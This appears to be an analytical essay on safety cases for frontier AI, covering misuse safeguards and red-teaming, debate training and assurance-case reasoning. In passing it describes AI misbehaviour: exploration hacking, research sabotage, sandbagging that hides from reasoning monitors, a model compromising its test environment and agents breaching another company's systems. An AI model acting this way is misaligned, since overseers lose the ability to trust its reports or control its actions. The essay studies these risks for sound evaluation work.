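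The hypothetical developer knows that the model without safeguards would give meaningful help to someone planning large-scale harm, so it cannot make an inability argument. Its safeguards include training the model to refuse, automated classifiers that block harmful requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, payments to people who report jailbreaks, and daily updates that fix the weaknesses these people find. The developer is concerned about novices with less than $30,000 and little relevant experience. An "attempt" means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in a particular way.

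The developer estimates how much the safeguards slow such a person down:

- Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
- Red-teamers try to get answers, and the developer grades each one from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer).
- The developer plots how many requests each red-teamer fulfilled against the time spent getting round the safeguards, and fits a trend to the results.

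Real account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer instead tells red-teamers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how much time to add.

The next step is what the paper calls an uplift model. Suppose that novices make *a* attempts a year and that each success causes damage *D*. Let f(t) describe how novices are distributed by the time t they are willing to spend, and let p(t) be the chance of success after that time. The subscript 0 stands for a world without the assistant, 1 for the assistant without safeguards, and 2 for the assistant with them. The annual risk with and without the assistant is then:

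R₂ = aD ∫ p₂(t) f(t) dt

R₀ = aD ∫ p₀(t) f(t) dt

The uplift is R₂ − R₀, the damage per year that the assistant adds. (The paper prints p₁ in the formula for R₀, which must be a slip, since R₀ is the risk when there is no assistant.) Experts estimate a, D, f and p₀. Capability tests help them to estimate p₁ and Q, the number of harmful requests that a novice makes per unit of time with the unprotected assistant. The red team's results supply E(r), the time it takes to get round the safeguards for r requests. One more equation connects them:

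p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

In words, a novice who needs r answers reaches the same chance of success as before, but only after spending the extra time E(r).

In an invented example, twenty novices make an attempt each year. Fifteen give up after four weeks and five persist for twelve. A successful attempt causes $1 billion of damage. With the unprotected assistant, a novice has no chance of success before the fourth week, a 1% chance after four weeks, 4% after eight and 10% after twelve.

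| Situation | Chance for those who stop at 4 weeks | Chance for those who stop at 12 weeks | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 0.2% | $10 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 10% | $650 million |
| Safeguards take up 8 of the 12 weeks | 0 | 1% | $50 million |
| Safeguards take up 4 of the 12 weeks | 0 | 4% | $200 million |

If the developer's limit is $100 million of added damage a year, safeguards that use up eight weeks pass, with an uplift of $40 million, but those that use up only four weeks fail, with an uplift of $190 million. The decision therefore depends on whether the red team's times are a fair guide to real users' times. It also depends on figures that no red team can check, such as the number of novices who make an attempt each year. If that number were 60 instead of 20, the eight-week safeguards would fail too, with an uplift of $120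 million.

Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they leave the acceptable level of risk as a symbol. They list six assumptions, some of which they say are false, though they think a developer can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. The same number, *a*, appears in both formulas, so the model leaves out any risk from people who would never have tried without the assistant. Another assumption is that novices make the same requests as they would without safeguards and only spend longer on them. If the safeguards are very good, this can make the uplift negative, because in the formula novices still spend weeks on an assistant that they would do better without. A cautious developer would not let p₂ fall below p₀.

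### What the safeguards argument leaves to dispute

The top claim, C0, is that the assistant does not increase the risk above the threshold. The claims under it are that the model can add significant risk only by helping novices along one pathway (C1), that the safeguards and the developer's policies keep that risk below the threshold (C2), and that the safeguards will stay in place (C3).

C1 claims that the model is unable to cause harm through any other pathway, based on an expert assessment of capability tests. A developer that gives up the inability argument for one kind of harm still needs it for the rest. The claim that the model behaves in tests as it will after release (C2.2.1.5) also rests partly on inability, because language models do not seem capable of faking good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That was a reasonable judgement about the models of early 2025,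 but each new model puts it in doubt again.

The most contestable claim is probably C2.2.1.4, which says that individual red-teamers are on average more competent than novices and just as well resourced and motivated. The developer hires them for their technical record, pays them large bonuses for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. Even so, a few dozen skilled people may miss something that one of a million users finds and posts online. The developer therefore keeps the red team working after release and lets it search the internet for methods that others have found.

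The outline has a gap at C2.3, which states that the current estimate of risk is below the threshold. This is a result the developer has to report, so the outline needs an evidence slot for it. Clymer and colleagues instead write that the claim follows from the definition of the threshold.

The developer also promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, a figure the paper calls arbitrary. To check whether a month is short enough, the paper simulates a sudden discovery that makes all the safeguards useless. With its example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because novices still need time to complete an attempt. The paper concedes that this argument is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests or a few days.

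Cyberattacks with a model like Astra may be harms of that sort. In the paper's evaluation, the developer closes new gaps after every three successful requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first, but with real users it would close them only every 24 hours. The justification is that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. This is plausible for someone doing slow practical work by hand, but much less so for someone whose model can find flaws and build exploits unsupervised. The capability that ruled out the inability argument for Astra would also make this version of the safeguards argument harder to defend.

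A developer could also argue that society has become better at withstanding attacks. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the AI Security Institute's summary of the work, gives the example of hardening critical infrastructure, which would lower D or the chances of success in the uplift model. This argument is also one of the few open to a developer that has published its model, since users can remove the safeguards from their own copies.

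### An argument from training

OpenAI's account of Astra also considers the danger that Astra might take harmful actions no user asked for, either inside the company or after release. The uplift model leaves this out. To test for it, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could try to compromise the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This supports a trustworthiness argument for the tested conditions but doesn't guarantee that Astra would behave the same way in others.

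In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) propose a safety case based on how a developer trains the model. They describe it as the first detailed sketch of a safety case for trustworthiness, and the first whose central evidence is theory about training. It addresses the risk that an AI agent doing research inside an AI company might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre. It spends perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take people one or two weeks, then sends back something like a research paper, and the developer resets the datacentre. A second copy of the model advises staff but cannot run code, and it would need a similar safety argument.

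People may be unable to judge the work of a system more capable than they are. In debate training, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a judge decides which of them earns the reward. In the paper's version, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. This is meant to make honesty the winning strategy, because each system gains by exposing the other's errors.

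Four claims carry the argument:

1. Training has brought the systems close to the best possible play.
2. At that level of play, the agent's answers are wrong in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a set limit.
4. The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

A problem for Claim 1 is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy during training so that training will not reinforce it. For example, a model might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that the model is not passing up rewards this way, and they say that nobody currently knows how to get it. They also claim that exploration hacking is the main way training can fall short of the best play, but they call this claim "mostly a hunch" and leave the slot for its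 evidence, E5.2, blank.

For claim 2, the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every possible argument and counterargument to the end and asks a judge about each. This procedure would take far too much computation to run, but a debate between good players should reach the same verdict by following a single line of argument, much as one game of Go shows who is the better player. The comparison fails if a system can win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find in a realistic amount of time. A new form of debate is meant to prevent this, but it requires the assumption that small changes in the estimated probabilities do not change the verdict, and the slot for that assumption, E5.5, is also blank. The judges are another difficulty because they are AI simulations of human judgement, which may reproduce people's systematic mistakes or add their own.

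Claim 3 depends on the developer continuing to check and retrain the agent during use. Claim 4 depends on low stakes, meaning that the most damage one decision can do, multiplied by the number of decisions between retraining rounds, is small compared with what is at stake overall. For sabotage, the developer estimates how many bad actions the sabotage would require and calculates whether the agent could get that many past the checks.

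Suppose a run contains 1,000 actions, 1% of actions are bad on average, and effective sabotage takes 50 bad actions. The average run has ten bad actions, and if they occurred independently, a run with 50 would be extremely unlikely. But an average of 1% over 100 runs allows 1,000 bad actions in total, and an agent that could choose when to act badly might put them all into one run. The argument therefore depends on frequent retraining and on agents in different runs being unable to coordinate. Buhl and colleagues raise the possibility that the agents could coordinate without communicating, since they are copies of the same system.

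The sketch states that its argument "is not strong with current techniques". Claims 3 and 4 also fail wherever a few bad actions could be catastrophic, which rules out a general release of a system like Astra with its full cyber capabilities. The sketch is most useful as a guide to what researchers still have to find out. Feakins and colleagues' complaint that safety cases for AI start too late does not apply to it, because a developer would have to plan training around it.

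### A framework meant for many kinds of argument

The safeguards example and the debate sketch each work out one argument in detail. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, try to supply parts from which a developer could build many. They reviewed 112 studies, collected up to August 2025, and sorted what they found into types:

- Claims can assert that a system is safe, either outright or compared with something else. They can also assert that it is safe within stated limits, or because of what it cannot or will not do.
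- Arguments can show that several layers of protection are enough together, that the system is no worse than a baseline, that the estimated risk is low enough, that the developer found and removed the cause of a failure, that limits on the system's capabilities hold, or that the developer followed recognised standards. (The abstract leaves out the one about capabilities.)
- Evidence can come from tests and user studies, benchmark comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records of real use, or study of the model's internal workings.

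In these terms, the safeguards example is a risk-based argument that combines tests with a risk model and a lot of expert judgement. The debate sketch relies on proofs, some of which do not exist yet. The types can overlap. For example, following a recognised framework counts both as showing low risk and as meeting standards.

Lee and colleagues' "intrinsic" argument covers limits inside the model. Their example combines the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm, however anyone modifies it, with the claim that its training makes it refuse. A capable model that refuses differs from an incapable one because someone may find a way round the refusal. A developer could therefore move from an inability argument to a trustworthiness argument and still call it "intrinsic", although the new argument would need completely different evidence.

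The framework is more helpful for comparative claims. Nobody can say in absolute terms how safe many AI systems are, so developers claim instead that a system is no worse than something else. Lee and colleagues found that studies often do this without stating whether anyone had shown the baseline to be safe or setting a limit on how much worse the system could be. No more than a tenth of the studies connected their claims to monitoring after release. Lee and colleagues want every template to require a named comparator or threshold, standards for the evidence, and a list of changes after which the developer must check the case again.

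The choice of baseline can change a safety case's conclusion. The cyber template's baseline is an apprentice, while the uplift model's is a world without the assistant. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the argument for a new model's safety is that it does at least as well on safety benchmarks as two earlier versions that people had used safely for over a year. This is weak evidence if the new model is also much more capable. Astra refused more cyber requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, but each request it does answer may do more harm.

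The paper also offers four patterns for recurring problems: hazards that only testing reveals, risk relative to a baseline, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on thresholds. In the pattern for newly revealed hazards, the developer limits access to the system, explains the cause of each problem, fixes it, and then estimates the remaining risk. This suits a fault, such as a model leaking its instructions, better than a dangerous skill, because defenders may be paying for that same skill. The paper's worked example is an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government, a much narrower use than those in the other papers.

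### What would force another change

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that inability and control arguments both require a model's capabilities to stay below some level. A control argument needs a red team that can devise attacks at least as good as the model's own, which becomes hard to claim once the model is about as capable as human experts. The paper concludes that developers of sufficiently advanced systems will have to argue that those systems are trustworthy. The debate sketch gives little reason to think that such an argument will be ready in time, so developers may have to restrict a system to uses that a weaker argument can still support.

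A developer could write the conditions for changing the argument into the safety case before testing begins, when it does not yet know which result would be convenient. The table lists possible conditions.

| Argument | What the developer must show | Most contested slot | Finding that would force a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause the harm even without safeguards | Whether the tests drew out everything the model can do | Scores so close to the threshold that the developer cannot rule out the capability. It then needs a safeguards argument |
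| Safeguards against misuse | Getting round the safeguards takes so much effort that the added risk stays acceptable | Whether the red team succeeds at least as quickly as real users will | Harm that takes less time than the developer needs to respond calls for tighter access or better public defences. Harmful actions that no user requested call for a trustworthiness argument |
| Honesty through debate | Training rewards correct answers, and the remaining errors cannot add up to a catastrophe | Whether the model held back during training | A use in which a few bad actions could be catastrophic. The developer then needs evidence about rare, worst-case behaviour |
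| Comparison with an earlier system | The new system is no more dangerous than one whose risk is already acceptable | Whether anyone showed that the earlier system was safe | A dangerous capability that the earlier system lacked. The developer then has to argue about the new system directly |
| Deference to AI advisers | The advisers judge safety at least as well as people do, and report honestly | Whether the advisers are trustworthy | An adviser that misreports or misses known dangers. People then have to assess the evidence themselves |

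## Telling a dispute about the argument from a dispute about the evidence

When an assessor rejects a safety case, the developer needs to know whether more evidence could change the assessor's mind. The developer can find out by asking whether each party would accept the top claim if every leaf claim were true. If both would, they agree about the argument and disagree about the evidence, and another experiment might resolve the dispute. If either would still reject the top claim, no experiment will help until somebody changes the argument.

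Suppose a developer argues that its model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it cannot help an amateur attack a water company. One assessor suspects that the evaluators gave up too early and scored the model's hacking ability too low. Another trusts the score but thinks an amateur would attack a hospital instead. The developer can answer the first assessor by testing the model again. The second would still want an argument that covers hospitals, even if the results for water companies improved.

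### Reasoning steps and evidential steps

The test relies on a basic property of deductive arguments. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, points out that people who agree on the premises of such an argument have to accept whatever follows from them by logic. (An assurance case is the same kind of document as a safety case, but its top claim can concern other properties, such as security or reliability.)

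In a shorter paper from the same year, *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby divides every case into reasoning steps, which lead from smaller claims to a larger one, and evidential steps, which lead from evidence to a leaf claim. He wants reviewers to judge reasoning steps by logic and evidential steps by something closer to probability.

Evidence about the world always leaves some doubt, so a reviewer has to decide whether it is strong enough to treat the leaf claim as settled. That depends on whether the evidence would probably have looked different if the claim were false. In Rushby's example, correct software has a 98.5% chance of passing its tests, but incorrect software has a 33% chance of passing too. One measure of how strongly evidence E supports a claim C is:

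(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

The score is 1 for decisive evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Here a pass scores about 0.5. If reviewers first make sure the software's specification is testable, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time and the score rises to 0.76. Rushby made these numbers up. He thinks such exercises mainly help people work out what evidence to look for.

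Rushby wants every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. One reason is that most cases are too long for anyone to take in whole, but reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time. If a step only makes its conclusion likely, reviewers must either treat the gap as negligible or search the rest of the case for something that fills it.

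His other reason is that nobody can measure the gap. Suppose that claims p₁ to pₙ support a claim c without guaranteeing it:

p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c

Unless the step is nonsense, some further assumption a would close the gap:

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ imply c

A developer should add the missing assumption to the argument if it knows what that assumption is. If it doesn't know, it cannot tell how much doubt the omission leaves.

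A side-claim is the assumption a, written down so that a reviewer can challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that with deductive steps "doubts have nowhere to hide". They suggest that a developer who cannot yet say what is missing early in a project add a side-claim that reads "something missing here" and leave it without evidence as a reminder.

No list of conditions is ever complete. A metal bar grows in proportion to its temperature, but not if something rigid encases it, or if somebody is hammering one end flat, and so on. Rushby admits that, philosophically, it is hubris to claim that a list contains every condition that matters. He still prefers that claim to a vague warning that there may be other conditions, because it gives reviewers something definite to challenge.

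This advice is difficult to follow for frontier AI. Goemans and colleagues, who wrote the cyber template, say it is hard to call any safety analysis complete because these systems are opaque and can do such a wide range of things. Rushby answers this kind of complaint by saying that assurance really is hard, and that an argument with looser steps only looks easier. If nobody can build a good argument for a system as designed, he would change the design.

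### Thresholds, breakdowns, proxies and data

Two people can agree on how much harm a model will do and disagree about whether that is acceptable. In the earlier invented example of safeguards against misuse, the assistant added $40 million of expected damage a year, and the developer's limit was $100 million. An assessor with a limit of $20 million would reject the case even if they accepted the $40 million estimate.

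The cyber template does not settle disputes about how much risk is acceptable, because its top claim refers only to "unacceptable" risk without setting a limit. Both parties could pass the conditional test with very different limits in mind, so they should write their limits down first. A dispute over how many deaths to risk for a model's benefits is an ethical one, although Rushby thinks assurance differs from ethics, where people may disagree about basic principles.

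The parties may disagree about what kind of threshold to use. Feakins and colleagues describe the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the person responsible stop reducing a risk when the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Under this rule, a model whose risk was well below a fixed limit could still fail if its developer had left out a cheap and effective safeguard. A safety engineer applying this rule and an AI developer applying a fixed limit could therefore agree on every number but disagree about whether the model's risk is acceptable.

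Disputes about completeness arise wherever the argument divides a claim into parts. In the cyber template, C1.x covers the list of risk domains and C3.x covers the choice of risk models. One counterexample refutes a claim of completeness, but failing to find one doesn't prove it. The parties must also agree on what belongs on the list. Clymer and colleagues, in their paper on the four categories of argument, considered only catastrophes, which they defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it can do that much damage, and who decides this.

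Disputes about proxies concern what test results imply about real harm. An assessor may accept every reported score but reject the choice of tasks (C5.1) or the pass marks (C5.2).

Disputes about data should be the easiest to settle. If an assessor suspects that the evaluators marked some answers wrongly, someone else can mark them again. However, accurate data can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that judges whether software has passed its tests. The developer checked the tool against the previous version of the software, but the requirements have since changed, so the check is no evidence that the tool handles the new ones correctly. An AI developer has a similar problem if it tests a model and then trains it further before release.

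### How agreement on the diagram can hide a dispute

Side-claims make the conditional test less informative. Suppose an assessor thinks that scores on capture-the-flag challenges are no guide to real attacks. This is an objection to the inference from scores to harm, but the template turns that inference into C5.1, a leaf claim with its own evidence slots. The assessor would accept the top claim if every leaf claim were true, since one of them is that the challenges are good proxies. The test therefore classes the disagreement as a dispute about evidence.

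Any argument can pass the test if the developer adds a suitable side-claim. For example, a developer could argue that its model is safe because it has a short name, and add the side-claim that models with short names are safe. If both claims were true, the model would be safe. So two parties can approve the same diagram even though one of them considers the argument hopeless.

It also helps to ask what the parties would conclude if they granted only the factual findings, such as the scores and the evaluators' records, and judged the side-claims for themselves. The table shows how four invented assessors might answer. All four oppose releasing a model that scored below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the threshold in the template's worked example.

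| Objection | Accepts the top claim if every leaf claim is true? | Accepts it if only the findings are true? | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any help to an amateur is unacceptable, even below apprentice level | No | No | Threshold of acceptable risk |
| The list of risk models leaves out targeted email fraud | Yes | No | Completeness (C3.x) |
| The challenges are nothing like a water company's systems | Yes | No | Proxy (C5.1) |
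| The evaluators marked some answers wrongly | Yes | Yes | Data (C7.1) |

Some side-claims are closer to findings than others because they can be tested. C7.x, the claim that the evaluators drew out everything the model can do, is labelled a side-claim, but further testing could show that it is false. Better experiments with human participants could settle much of C5.2. No experiment can establish that the list of risk models in C3.x is complete. After finding the disputed claim, the parties still need to ask what would change each other's minds about it.

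A leaf claim can also hide an argument by being too large. C2.2, the claim about novel attacks, rests directly on evidence that the developer has procedures for monitoring and emergencies. Because C2.2 is a leaf claim, the conditional test simply grants it, and an assessor who thinks that monitoring would be too slow has no smaller claim to reject. Goemans and colleagues do mention that harm might outpace monitoring, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a model. The developer could turn these worries into claims by arguing separately that:

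- it would notice a novel attack before the attack did serious damage;
- it would act on the discovery, even if that meant taking a profitable model off the market;
- taking the model offline would stop the harm.

An assessor could then accept the last claim and reject the first.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues object to much more than C2.2. They mainly object that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without the lifelong safety work behind it. They also note that none of the frontier AI safety case research they list has been formally peer reviewed.

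In safety engineering, the argument comes from risk management. Engineers identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of harm from the rest. A named person then accepts responsibility for the remaining risk. Clymer and colleagues instead wrote about a "deployment window", a limited period after release. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute have suggested separate cases for stages such as pretraining. Feakins and colleagues think this overlooks how decisions at one stage affect risks at another. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for less capable systems, and reply that a dangerous and opaque system needs a safe organisation even more.

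Part of this objection is about evidence. If every leaf claim in the cyber template were true, including the side-claims, the model could not provide the dangerous help, and it would not matter how the developer had built it. An engineer might accept this but doubt that anyone can establish those claims by testing a finished model. Design records would then be useful extra evidence. For example, low scores on hacking tests are easier to believe if the developer removed hacking material from the training data.

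If the top claim covers the model's whole life, a reviewer who objects that the tests were run only on the day of release is disputing the argument. Those tests cannot show that the developer will keep the safeguards working or withdraw the model when they fail, so the top claim does not follow even if every leaf claim about the test results is true.

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their preferred approach with a short example in Goal Structuring Notation. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under this they put two "hazardous events": deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims by behaving as its developers want, and the model's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities. For each, they argue that the developer has controls in place during development, at deployment and afterwards. They take the evidence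 from published research, including work on filtering training data and blocking jailbreaks.

Their discussion of CBRN capabilities shows how the process might run. The danger comes partly from the training data, which is too large for the developer to clean completely. The developer uses people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse harmful requests. Because this is imperfect, the developer adds training in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before answering. The person responsible for the risk may then accept what remains, and also accept that training on people's ratings can make a model tell users what they want to hear.

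This has an advantage over the cyber template, because a reviewer can ask why the developer chose these controls and not others. But the example would fail the conditional test. Feakins and colleagues say they chose two hazardous events out of many, so the top goal would not follow even if the developer controlled both perfectly. They also use their terms loosely. They define a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm and a hazard as a potential source of harm, and by those definitions deceptive alignment and CBRN capabilities are hazards rather than hazardous events. These faults are forgivable because they present the argument as basic and plan to develop it, but the problem of completeness is as hard for them as for Goemans and colleagues.

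Safety engineers also disagree among themselves about the form of a good argument. Feakins and colleagues use a notation that has a marker for attaching a statement of confidence to a claim. But Rushby knows of no way to assess what such statements add to a reasoning step, and suspects that many of them serve no purpose.

### A safety case for the whole system

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, offer a broader alternative. (Habli also co-wrote the paper by Feakins and colleagues, so these are not independent criticisms.) BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument is meant to balance safety against values such as fairness, integrate technical questions with social and ethical ones, and stay grounded in established safety practice. It has four parts:

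- The ethics argument explains the trade-offs between safety and other principles, and why the people affected or their representatives accept them.
- The system argument covers the product or procedure that uses the model, such as a car or a hospital service, along with its backups and human oversight.
- A third argument covers models trained for one purpose, and concentrates on their training data, test data and safety requirements.
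- A fourth covers the dangerous capabilities and safeguards of general-purpose models.

The cyber template would fit into the fourth part. Habli and colleagues consider that part essential but insufficient, because a model does not cause harm on its own. In their example, taken from Google DeepMind, the dangerous capability is significantly helping a non-expert to develop known biological threats. Harm also requires a non-expert who wants to hurt people and has the resources to do it. Habli and colleagues want the argument to separate facts about the model from facts about society. This would help sort disagreements, because two parties might agree about what a model can do but disagree about how many people would misuse it.

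*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a related criticism of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the research. The paper contrasts the dominant, technical understanding of safety with that of the system safety discipline, relying mainly on the engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson would not obviously support the BIG argument, since Habli and colleagues cite her among the critics who find little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation.

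A hospital might use a well-tested model and still harm patients because staff do not feel free to question its advice. A reviewer could therefore accept every leaf claim in a developer's case and still deny that the model is safe to use in the hospital. The developer could reply that its case did not cover hospitals. The two would have different top claims and would need to agree on one before the conditional test could help. Habli and colleagues define a general-purpose model as one that its developer creates without explicitly considering the final system, so someone closer to the hospital would probably have to write the system argument.

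### Replies from the AI Security Institute

The institute accepts part of the criticism. Habli and colleagues quote its statement that safety cases for frontier AI "should make arguments about more than just the technical system", and the institute had made a similar concession in its companion to the cyber template. Goemans and colleagues did not think anyone in 2024 could write a full safety case covering a frontier model's whole life, and they offered their template as a building block for one. This is a fair defence of the template, but it is less convincing when a developer releases a model on the strength of that one block.

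The AI Security Institute's 2024 research plan lists "How much structure is ideal?" among the questions on which researchers widely disagree. The institute was unsure of the answer, but expected most of the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments, whatever the structure. If so, a template can help the parties find the leaf claim they disagree about, but will do little to settle it.

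Another question in the plan is whether sufficiently capable models will try to subvert safety measures. In the cyber template, this comes up under C8.2, the claim about sandbagging. Under the conditional test, this is a dispute about evidence, but the evidence may be hard to get because a model that deliberately failed a test might look the same as one that could not pass it. More scores from the same test would not help, so the parties would need a different kind of experiment.

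### Whether templates make disagreements easier to find

The AI Security Institute claims that a template makes it "easier to spot and discuss areas of concrete disagreement". It says feedback on the cyber template exposed many disagreements, and it hopes the feedback began to resolve them. Its announcement does not list the disagreements or compare the discussions with reviews of the same argument in ordinary prose.

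The published criticism gives the claim some support. Feakins and colleagues could cite C2.2 by number and say what was wrong with it, which would have been harder if the argument had been spread across a system card (the report a company publishes about a new model). Their larger objection, that the template includes too little about how the developer built the model, doesn't correspond to any numbered item. A template probably helps more with disagreements about what it contains than with those about what it omits.

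A brief search found no controlled studies in which several reviewers assessed the same assurance case. The available research mostly covers what practitioners say they do. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, note that researchers have proposed many methods for assessing confidence but that little is known about their use in practice. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews of 45 to 60 minutes with nine practitioners. Its measure of agreement shows how consistently the researchers sorted the interview answers into themes, not whether practitioners would reach the same verdict on a case.

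The nearest comparison is *Three empirical studies on the agreement of reviewers* (2012), in which people used a checklist to rate the quality of software engineering experiments. Individual reviewers agreed poorly in the first two studies, and joint reviews did better. In the third study, agreement was poor for everyone and worse for teams of two or three than for individuals. The paper recommends using three independent reviewers and taking the median rating. Reviewing a safety case is a different task, but the results give reason to doubt that a shared form is enough to make reviewers agree, or that discussion will reliably resolve their disagreements.

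Rushby gives no measurements of how useful diagrams are, but he thinks they may help people find their way around a large case. He doubts that they help much with judging it, because the reviewer still has to read the justification for each step and work out exactly what each claim means.

Researchers could test the institute's claim by giving some reviewers a completed template and others the same content as prose, with known flaws planted in the side-claims and in the data. They would then count how many flaws each group found and how often two reviewers who both rejected the case did so because of the same claim.

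## Supplying the evidence: access, attestation and outside testing

Even when a developer and an assessor agree that their dispute is about evidence, someone has to produce it, and a frontier AI developer holds nearly everything an assessor would want to examine. An evidence slot can contain the developer's results, an assessor's tests, an assessor's reading of the developer's internal data, or an attestation, a formal statement by the developer that something is true. Most slots will need a mixture, because each kind of evidence requires the reader to take something different on trust.

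### What each kind of evidence leaves unverified

The developer's own results are the easiest evidence to get, but a reader who relies on them has to assume that the developer ran the tests as described, reported the bad results along with the good ones, and tested the version it released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case in which readers had little other evidence. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute could not check this because it was unable to properly test the final configuration. OpenAI may have been right, but tests of earlier configurations could not have confirmed its claim.

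An assessor that runs its own tests no longer depends on the developer's account of the results, but it still depends on the developer for the model, and its scores mean little unless it also reports its method. In its guidance on outside evaluations, OpenAI says that testers of safeguards should aim for the strongest credible attack, then report which safeguards were on, how they attacked them and how much effort they could devote to it. OpenAI also warns that a standard harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks) can make a model look weaker than it is, so accurate scores may still understate the danger.

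*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive or undermine their developers, argues that tests of a finished model also miss whatever went wrong during development. Some of the most severe failures may happen while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo's example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The failure arose too early for a test of the final version to catch it.

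To cover such risks, an assessor has to read the developer's internal records. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how hard this can be. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than human researchers'. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An assessor in this position cannot be sure that it noticed everything in the records, and is even less able to tell whether the developer's systems recorded everything that mattered.

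Attestation is for facts that an assessor cannot check in any of these ways. It is most useful for claims that a company never did something, because training code can show what the company did in one run, but no single file can rule something out for every run. The fact itself remains unverified, however. The signer may be lying, or may be honest but misinformed, which is probably the greater danger when many teams work on the same model. A good attestation would therefore state how the company checked.

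### The assurances behind METR's report on GPT-5

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 was an early case of an assessor relying partly on a developer's assurances. METR measured the model's capabilities itself and used AI to review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that this review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also caught many cases of cheating. OpenAI then answered a new "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that neither the capability measurements nor the monitoring results were misleading. METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to cause harm by automating AI research or through rogue replication, in which a model copies itself and operates outside human control.

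In a safety case, the answers would support side-claims. They support the inference from METR's scores to what GPT-5 can really do, but are not direct evidence of its capabilities. The public can judge the answers only in part. Lucas Sato of METR said that the published report leaves out some details of the checklist and its specific wording, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions.

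In a later evaluation, from November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, with "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". (Affordances are the tools and permissions a model has.) Someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot see most of these things, so METR presumably relied on OpenAI for at least some of the information. The table shows what could follow if a developer gave a false answer about each of them.

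| The developer says there is no risky change in | What may be true instead | What happens to the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Affordances | The model will have tools or permissions that it lacked in the tests | The scores may understate what it can do |
| Architecture | The model can do more of its thinking without writing it down | Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence that the model tried its best |
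| Training incentives | Training rewarded reasoning that looks harmless | The same, and the scores become doubtful too, because the model may have been holding back |

Rushby's measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim runs from 0 for worthless evidence to 1 for decisive evidence. An example with invented numbers shows how much this strength can depend on one answer from the developer. The claim is that a model is not underperforming on purpose, and the evidence is a review of its reasoning that finds no sign of this. A model that is trying its best passes the review 98% of the time. A model that is holding back passes 20% of the time if its reasoning is an accurate record of its thinking, but 90% of the time if training has taught it to keep thoughts of underperforming out of its reasoning. The developer attests that no such training took place.

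| How likely the attestation is to be true | Chance that a model holding back passes the review | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 0.66 |
| 90% | 27% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.28 |
| 0% | 90% | 0.04 |

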